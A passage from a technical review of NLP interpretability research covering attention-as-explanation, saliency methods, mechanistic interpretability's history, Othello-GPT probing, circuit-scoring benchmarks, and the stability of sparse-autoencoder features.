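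The original LSTM's weights helped the small network more than the weights the network learned itself. The adversary's weights were usually much worse, and on SST and IMDB they were worse than equal weights. On Anemia, however, the adversary's weights scored 0.932 and the original weights 0.931. Wiegreffe and Pinter note that most Anemia records are positive and that positive records tend to contain a few telling words. The adversary's weights therefore stayed closer to the original ones.

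This is good evidence that trained attention finds words relevant to the task. It is weaker evidence about how the LSTM makes its predictions, for the same reason that a probe's accuracy is. The IMDB adversary classified reviews as well as the original LSTM, but its attention weights reduced the small network's F1 to 0.700. An LSTM can evidently be accurate while giving high attention weights to unhelpful words.

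### Faithful or plausible

Much of the disagreement comes from whether an explanation has to be faithful to the model or only plausible to people. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) urged researchers to make this distinction explicit. Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that if a plausible explanation is enough, the existence of other explanations is no objection, and researchers should test attention by asking people, which Jain and Wallace had not done. Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted that the objection has merit for faithful explanations. If a model can produce the same prediction with very different weights, a researcher cannot tell from the weights alone how it got from the words to the output.

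An explanation can help people without being faithful to the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because they would trust the model more when it was right, but the highlighted words would have nothing to do with how the model reached its prediction. If a judge relies on a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be worse than none.

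They also identified the assumptions behind the two 2019 papers. Jain and Wallace assumed that a model which makes similar decisions on similar inputs must be reasoning similarly, so its explanations should be similar. Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary depends more on the assumption that two models with the same predictions reason in the same way. Both assumptions are doubtful. The original network and its adversary may reach the same answers through different reasoning, in which case two different heatmaps could each be faithful to its own network.

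Jacovi and Goldberg thought researchers would always find a counterexample to any method, because an explanation simplifies what the model does. They proposed measuring *how* faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input. The Diabetes results suit this approach, because attention seems to be a much better guide to positive predictions than to negative ones.

### Saliency methods

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, asked why anyone who wants to know which words mattered should use attention at all. Researchers already had saliency methods, which they had designed for this purpose:

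- *Gradient × input* multiplies a word's gradient by its input vector. The gradient alone measures how sensitive the model is to the word, while the product estimates how much the word contributed to the prediction.
- *Integrated gradients* averages the gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, because the gradient at the real input can be close to zero when the model is confident.
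- *Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) starts from the output score and divides it among the inputs of each layer in turn, back to the words.
- *Occlusion* removes a word and measures the change in the output, as leave-one-out does.

Saliency methods typically follow the whole computation from the words to the output, while attention weights describe one step, after the encoder may already have mixed information from different words. Attention is easy to read off, but a gradient takes only one line of code and one extra pass through the network. Critics of attention had also used gradients as the standard to judge it by, so Bastings and Filippova wondered why those critics would not simply use the gradients. Their argument applies to developers who want faithful scores for individual words. They still thought attention's role inside a model was worth studying, and allowed that attention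 might help users with other goals.

Saliency methods also have problems. Leave-one-out removes a word, which may produce a text unlike anything in the training data, and the model may react to the unusual text instead of the lost information. At the 2025 workshop, You, Zeng and colleagues showed in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* that one recent form of LRP can give different explanations for the same function. Suppose a network computes 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, and the method splits the relevance of every product equally between its two factors. If the network computes (2 × 3) × 4, the three inputs receive 6, 6 and 12. If it computes 2 × (3 × 4), they receive 12, 6 and 6. Leave-one-out gives each input 24 in both cases, since setting any of them to zero makes the output zero. Its scores are consistent, but they add up to 72 for an output of 24. Separate scores can't describe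 a product well because each input's effect depends on the others.

You et al. then compared several methods with leave-one-out on BERT. AttnLRP sends relevance back through both the attention weights and the vectors they multiply. CP-LRP treats the weights as constants and sends relevance back only through the vectors. Attention rollout uses only the attention weights, which it multiplies across successive layers.

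| Method | Correlation with leave-one-out, SST | Correlation with leave-one-out, IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 |

Attention alone did badly, as Bastings and Filippova would expect, but integrated gradients did no better. Leave-one-out is also an imperfect reference. You et al. tested each method by deleting words in order of importance and comparing the result with deleting the least important words first. On IMDB, the gap between the two orders was 6.75 for CP-LRP and 3.14 for leave-one-out. Leave-one-out probably scored lower because long reviews are repetitive, so deleting one negative word changes little when several others remain. Researchers who replace attention with a saliency method therefore still need to check whether the explanation is faithful.

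### What carries over to transformers

The 2019 dispute was mostly about networks with one attention operation, whereas BERT has 144 attention heads in 12 layers. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019), presented at the second BlackboxNLP, studied all of them. It treated each head as a classifier that picks whichever word gets the most attention. One head linked direct objects to their verbs with 86.8% accuracy, and another linked words like "the" to their nouns with 94.3% accuracy. Always choosing the word at the best fixed distance got 40.0% and 51.7%, respectively. A third head found an earlier mention of the same person or thing 65% of the time, close to the 69% achieved by a simple rule-based system. No head captured grammar as a whole. The best one found the correct grammatical parent for 34.5% of words, compared with 26.3% for always choosing the next word.

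These results show that attention patterns match grammatical relations, not that BERT's predictions depend on those patterns. Clark and colleagues also found that in layers 6 to 10, more than half of all attention went to a marker that separates passages of text. Although these weights were large, their gradients were tiny, so changing the weights slightly would barely have affected the output. In the head for direct objects, words that were not nouns mostly attended to the marker. Clark and colleagues suggested that a head attends to the marker when its usual function does not apply, since its weights must still add up to one.

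The mixing problem carries over to transformers, because every layer after the first works on vectors that earlier layers have already combined. Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Explain't*, found that a word's vector no longer closely resembled the original by the middle layers. However, a probe might still recover the word's identity from the changed vector. The researchers also shuffled the word vectors and added noise to the attention scores, and the attention maps still looked linguistically structured. They describe how the maps looked without measuring it, so the evidence is thin. Still, a map that looks sensible on scrambled input cannot count as evidence of what the model does with real input.

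In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) added a constant to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation in every head and layer of language models that predict the next word. This raised attention to those tokens by 16–24%, but GPT-2 and the smaller of two Llama 3.2 models did not improve significantly. The larger Llama model got worse, though that test used only two random seeds, and OPT-1.3B improved at short distances and got worse at longer ones. They concluded that average attention describes the computation but does not determine it.

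That conclusion is too broad for the experiment. They confirmed the increase in attention only at a distance of five tokens (words or pieces of words), and they changed all heads at once, so the result is weak evidence about any particular head. They also argue that models whose attention fades faster with distance are not worse at retrieving facts, but their clearest comparison suggests otherwise. At 80 tokens, attention had fallen by about 90% in the smaller Llama model and 82% in OPT, and OPT picked the right name out of four 84.0% of the time, compared with 58.5% for the Llama model.

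*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) introduces a more promising method, AT2, which learns how much to rely on each attention head. Its developers remove random parts of the input, record how the model's output changes, and fit a coefficient for each head so that the weighted attention predicts these changes. For a new text, AT2 needs only the attention weights and the learned coefficients. It was about as reliable as methods that repeat the removals for every text, and it used far less computation. Simply averaging attention over heads and layers was often quite inaccurate. When the developers used AT2 to drop unimportant passages from the context, models answered questions better.

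Attention weights can help explain a transformer's output once interventions have shown which heads matter. According to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), the dispute over whether attention weights explain predictions led to a wider shift among researchers, from visualizing attention to intervening on individual heads.

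## What "mechanistic" adds to interpretability

Researchers who intervene on attention heads or other parts of a model often call their work mechanistic interpretability. The name suggests an account of how the model produces its output, but people also use it for work that gives no such account. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, distinguished four senses:

- *Narrow technical*: research that finds causal mechanisms inside a model, the steps by which its internal representations turn an input into an output.
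- *Broad technical*: any research that describes a model's internals, such as its weights or activations.
- *Narrow cultural*: research by one community, which grew out of AI safety forums and a series of articles called Circuits that began in 2020.
- *Broad cultural*: all research on AI interpretability, particularly of language models.

Induction heads, which are attention heads that help a model continue a repeated pattern, are mechanistic in all four senses. Given "ABABA", some heads locate an earlier "A" and others attend to the token that came after it, which makes "B" more likely. Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described them in 2022. Some researchers want a stricter definition that requires a complete causal path from input to output. Induction heads would not meet it, because they don't account for how the model recognizes the repetition beforehand or turns the result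 into a prediction afterwards.

A part-of-speech probe like Hewitt and Liang's describes a model's internals without testing what they cause, so it is mechanistic only in the broad technical and broad cultural senses. If someone from the AI safety forums ran the same experiment, it would also be mechanistic in the narrow cultural sense.

Activation patching tests causal effects directly by replacing an activation with the one the model computed on another input. Jesse Vig's and Atticus Geiger's teams both applied it to neural networks in 2020, Geiger's in a BlackboxNLP paper. In a popular 2022 guide, *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, Neel Nanda credited it to a 2022 paper on ROME, a method for editing facts in a language model. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, he also classed activation patching as mechanistic and ROME, which uses it, as not mechanistic.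 A technical definition that would support this distinction is hard to find.

Only the narrow technical sense of "mechanistic" helps to decide whether a pattern shows how a model reaches its output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use a similar definition in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey Saphra co-wrote. They require a mechanistic study to examine a model's internals and to support causal claims with interventions. A probe can therefore become part of a mechanistic analysis once researchers use the direction it finds to intervene. They add that changing a behaviour is much weaker evidence than identifying the mechanism behind it.

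### From computer vision to language models

Chris Olah coined the term and first used it publicly in the Circuits articles, which OpenAI researchers published from March 2020 to April 2021. The articles were about networks that process images. Interpretability in computer vision then mostly meant saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a classification, and researchers were growing sceptical of them. Olah wanted a name that would distinguish from them circuit analysis, in which he and his colleagues tried to work out from a network's weights what its neurons do and how they combine.

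Several of these researchers moved to Anthropic and turned to language models in 2021. Nelson Elhage and colleagues described their aim as reverse engineering a transformer's computations, much as a programmer recovers readable source code from a compiled program. This had been a new direction in computer vision, but NLP researchers had already been studying neurons, attention heads and hidden states for years.

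The two communities had little contact. Many of the newcomers came from outside NLP or even outside machine learning, often because they thought language models might threaten humanity's survival and hoped understanding the models would reduce the danger. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their research on blogs and forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, in chat groups, and at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed publication because it might speed up the development of dangerous AI. Many NLP researchers did not know this community existed. Even in 2024, Leonard Bereska and Efstratios Gavves wrote in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* that the most accessible introductions were scattered across blogs and lists.

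The organizers of BlackboxNLP 2023 invited mechanistic researchers to a panel, where participants discussed the divide. Nanda conceded that his community had begun to submit to general machine learning conferences but not to the specialized NLP venues with similar aims. ACL's preprint rules had been one obstacle, which ACL has since removed.

### The charge of reinvention

By then, NLP researchers were complaining on social media that the newer community was repeating their work. Yonatan Belinkov wrote in 2023 that a paper on controlling models through their representations ignored about five years of earlier research. Jacob Andreas joked about the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Saphra and Wiegreffe note that NLP researchers had already linked individual neurons to sentiment and syntax, used sparse encodings before sparse autoencoders (SAEs) became popular, and argued over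 whether a model uses the information a probe can decode. The language model reading lists in popular guides to mechanistic interpretability often start in 2021 or 2022, so newcomers could easily miss this earlier work.

The charge is fair for many of the methods, and activation patching is a clear example. But Saphra and Wiegreffe write from the older community (Wiegreffe co-wrote "Attention is not not Explanation"), and they sort papers by their authors' backgrounds and networks, which takes some judgement. They also give the newcomers credit. Earlier NLP studies had described what individual attention heads do, while the work on induction heads explained how pairs of heads interact. Newer studies also use causal tests more often to support their interpretations of attention patterns. The newer community brought much of the field's recent growth, along with millions of dollars in research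 grants.

In his guide, Nanda wrote that mechanistic interpretability "feels distinct" and pointed to its culture and "research taste". *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023), a paper at that year's workshop, gives a more concrete answer, which is that linear representations provide "a foothold into understanding a system". In a transformer, every attention head and every small network between the attention layers adds its output to a running total, the residual stream. If a property corresponds to a direction in that total, researchers can calculate how much each component contributed to it, and so trace where the information came from as well as detect it.

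### Probing and intervention in Othello

Othello is a board game in which players place black or white discs on an 8 × 8 board and capture a line of the opponent's discs by enclosing it. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict legal next moves from lists of earlier moves. The model received neither the rules nor a picture of the board. A non-linear probe could still recover the positions of the discs from the model's activations, but linear probes did poorly.

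Nanda and colleagues showed that the linear probes had failed because of their labels. The probes predicted whether each square was black, white or empty, but the model represents whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is. The direction for "mine" therefore corresponds to black on one turn and white on the next. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", a linear probe classified 99.6% of squares correctly at the best layer, compared with 74.8% with the old labels. Guessing each square's most likely state at each turn scored 61.8%, and a linear probe on a network with random weights scored about 34%.

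They changed this information to test whether the model uses it. They turned one of the opponent's discs into the current player's by adding a multiple of the "mine" direction for that square to the residual stream at every layer. They then compared the model's most probable moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting illegal moves it included and legal moves it missed as errors. The table gives the average number of errors over 1,000 positions. The earlier method adjusted the activations step by step until a non-linear probe detected the new board.

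| Change to the board | No intervention | Earlier method | Adding a direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

This is stronger evidence than Giulianelli and colleagues had in 2018, when their intervention made the model more accurate. Here, the intervention changed the model's moves to match the altered board, even though that made them wrong for the real game.

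Nanda and colleagues also traced how the model finds empty squares. A square stays empty until someone plays there, and attention heads in the first layer pass on which moves have occurred. A probe distinguished empty squares from occupied ones with 76.8% accuracy before those heads and 98.9% immediately after them.

However, the board does not explain all of the model's predictions. From about the middle of the game, and more often towards the end, the model sometimes settled on the correct moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board became decodable. Interventions on endgame positions still worked, with 0.11 errors on average. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model has several circuits for choosing moves, and that some don't need the whole board. A follow-up, *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), got similar intervention results in a network half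 as deep as the original, with four layers and one head per layer.

### How researchers score a circuit

In Othello, researchers know the correct board and can check a proposed mechanism against it. For ordinary language they rarely have such a reference, so they measure how much of the model's behaviour a circuit can reproduce. A common test uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Researchers keep the activations that pass through the circuit and replace everything else with activations from another input, for example one with different names. They then measure m, how strongly the model prefers the right answer, and calculate

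faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full model) − m(empty))

where m(empty) is the result with every component replaced. If the full model scores 4, the empty baseline 0 and the circuit 3, faithfulness is 0.75. With a baseline of 2, the same circuit would get only 0.5. The formula comes from Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), *Sparse Feature Circuits*. It is narrower than the idea of a faithful explanation, because a circuit can reproduce a behaviour without anyone understanding what its parts do.

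A circuit can also have a faithfulness above 1 if it leaves out components that normally work against the right answer. Whether this is good depends on the researcher's aim, so *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), uses two measures. Both summarize faithfulness over circuits of different sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections upwards. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, so it favors circuits that do the task well. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1, so it favors circuits that behave like the model, and its best value is 0. A faithfulness of 1.25 improves the CPR but worsens the CMD.

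Across four kinds of task and four language models, random circuits had CMDs between 0.68 and 0.75, while the best method overall, EAP-IG-inputs, had CMDs between 0.00 and 0.22. EAP-IG-inputs uses gradients to estimate how much each connection matters, which is much faster than patching connections one by one.

Patching each connection separately measures its effect exactly, yet it was not reliably better. It reached a CMD of 0.02 on the names task with GPT-2 but a much worse 0.49 with Qwen-2.5. In a model trained to contain a known circuit, it ranked the connections worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.28. Mueller and colleagues ran this slow method on fewer examples, which may explain part of the result. They also note that the effects of single connections may not predict what happens when many change together.

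### Locating a single variable

The benchmark's other track tests whether researchers can find where a model represents one quantity in a calculation. To add 17 and 25, a person carries a one, because 7 + 5 is more than 9. Adding 30 and 47 needs no carry. If a researcher is right that certain parts of an activation represent the carry, replacing those parts during 17 + 25 with the same parts from 30 + 47 should change the answer from 42 to 32. The score is the percentage of such tests in which the output changes as predicted.

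The parts can be individual numbers in the vector, which the benchmark calls neurons, or the features of an SAE. A neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, and researchers developed SAEs to separate those concepts. Mueller and colleagues selected neurons and SAE features by the same procedure. They also tested distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains new directions specifically for the variable in question. The table shows average scores across layers.

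| Variable and model | Whole vector (%) | Neurons (%) | SAE features (%) | DAS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right answer, multiple choice, Gemma-2 | 43 | 56 | 48 | 79 |
| Letter of the right answer, multiple choice, Gemma-2 | 62 | 89 | 76 | 95 |
| Carry in addition, Llama-3.1 | 35 | 52 | 41 | 52 |
| Continent of a city, Gemma-2 | 48 | 63 | 64 | 75 |

SAE features never beat neurons by more than one point on average in the benchmark's comparisons, and they were often much worse. This is a serious result for a method meant to find better units than neurons. The benchmark covers only publicly available SAEs and variables the researchers chose beforehand, so SAEs may still help discover concepts nobody thought to look for. A low score can also mean that the hypothesis about the model is wrong. For example, every method performed at about chance on addition with Gemma-2, and the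 model may not add by carrying.

The BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task invited others to improve on these results. Four teams entered ten methods, eight for circuits and two for causal variables (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*). One circuit team combined the scores of several existing methods. Another removed connections whose effect switched between helpful and harmful across examples, and improved how the remaining ones were selected. The third scored whole paths through the model instead of single connections.

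| Method | CPR, names, GPT-2 | CPR, names, Qwen-2.5 | CPR, multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | CMD, names, GPT-2 | CMD, names, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | – | – | – | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Combined methods | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Stable connections | 1.89 | 1.71 | 1.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Whole paths | 2.24 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.57 |

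No method was best on every measure. Scoring whole paths worked well on GPT-2 but badly on Qwen-2.5. On multiple-choice questions with Llama-3.1, the stable-connections method had a better CPR than EAP-IG-inputs (1.22 versus 1.05) but a worse CMD (0.45 versus 0.14).

The only team on the causal-variable track added non-linear functions to DAS. For the variable representing a city's continent in Llama-3.1, a small neural network raised the average score from 75% to 83%, and a simpler function raised it to 84%. The simpler function did not improve the score on addition. The organizers warned that a flexible non-linear method can find almost any variable, including one the model does not contain, much as a powerful probe can memorize its labels. Interventions that rely on such a method therefore need controls, as probes do.

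### Sparse autoencoders for steering

Researchers also use SAEs to steer a model's output towards a concept. An earlier benchmark, AxBench, had found that they did this poorly. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) argued that researchers had been choosing the wrong features. They usually picked a feature by looking at the texts that activate it, but a feature that responds to a concept does not necessarily make the model write about it. One feature in Gemma-2 responded strongly to the word "primary". Increasing it had no useful effect, and at high strength the model repeated "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Another feature made the model write coherently about hair, although the texts that activated it had no apparent connection to hair.

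They therefore selected features by intervention. They increased each feature while the model processed the neutral phrase "In my experience," and checked whether words associated with the feature became more probable. Features that passed this test were mostly in later layers, and few features both responded to a concept and produced it.

On AxBench, SAE steering had scored 0.191 at layer 20 and 0.140 at layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B. With the selected features, it scored 0.546 and 0.470. Selection accounts for only part of the gain, since their own runs without it already scored 0.293 and 0.387, but it nearly doubled the score at layer 20. Even with selection, the scores remain well below the 1.07 achieved by giving the model a written instruction. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise found that choosing features only by how strongly they correlate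 with a behaviour works less well than it could.

These results are compatible with the benchmark's. A feature that reliably makes a model write about hair is useful for steering, even if it isn't the variable the model uses to answer a question about hair.

### Replacement networks and their errors

Researchers also build circuits out of features. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) presented *circuit-tracer*, a library for doing this, at that year's workshop. It uses transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict the output of one of the model's small networks from its input. The library draws a graph of the features that led to a prediction, and users can change a feature to check their interpretation of it. One example traces Gemma-2's prediction after "The keys on the cabinet" and includes a feature that responds to plural subjects.

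Three of the four authors were at Anthropic and the other was at the University of Amsterdam. A tool from the Circuits tradition appeared at BlackboxNLP with a question about verb agreement as an example, which is a good sign that the communities are converging. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) has since used the library. The graphs have two main gaps. They take the attention weights as given, so they often miss the features that determine where the model attends. They also contain error nodes for whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce, and when these carry much of the effect, the graph may miss important mechanisms.

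In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) tested how stable the features of SAEs and transcoders are, which they call interpretable replacement networks. They replaced one content word in a sentence with a synonym, choosing the replacement that changed the features most, and compared the lists of the 20 most active features before and after. They divided the number of shared features by the number that appear in either list, so two lists with 10 features in common score 10/30, or 0.33.

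Across layers, the average was 0.37 for GPT-2's SAEs and 0.78 for Gemma 2 2B's. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, these figures fell to 0.13 and 0.54. In one example, the main features changed from ones about growing a pathogen to ones about workplace culture, and a safety auditor who relied on them would have approved a dangerous request.

Some of this instability may come from the model itself. When one word was swapped for a synonym, the model's next-word prediction changed 21% of the time, and an accurate replacement network should change with it. Ladner and Althoff therefore also calculated guaranteed limits on how far a replacement network can differ from the part of the model it replaces, across a range of similar inputs. They did this mainly for GPT-2, one layer at a time, and found substantial differences that grew in later layers. Training one of GPT-2's SAEs using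 these limits reduced the guaranteed maximum error by about 90%, but they could prove for only two or three of its 20 most active features that the feature would survive a change of synonyms.
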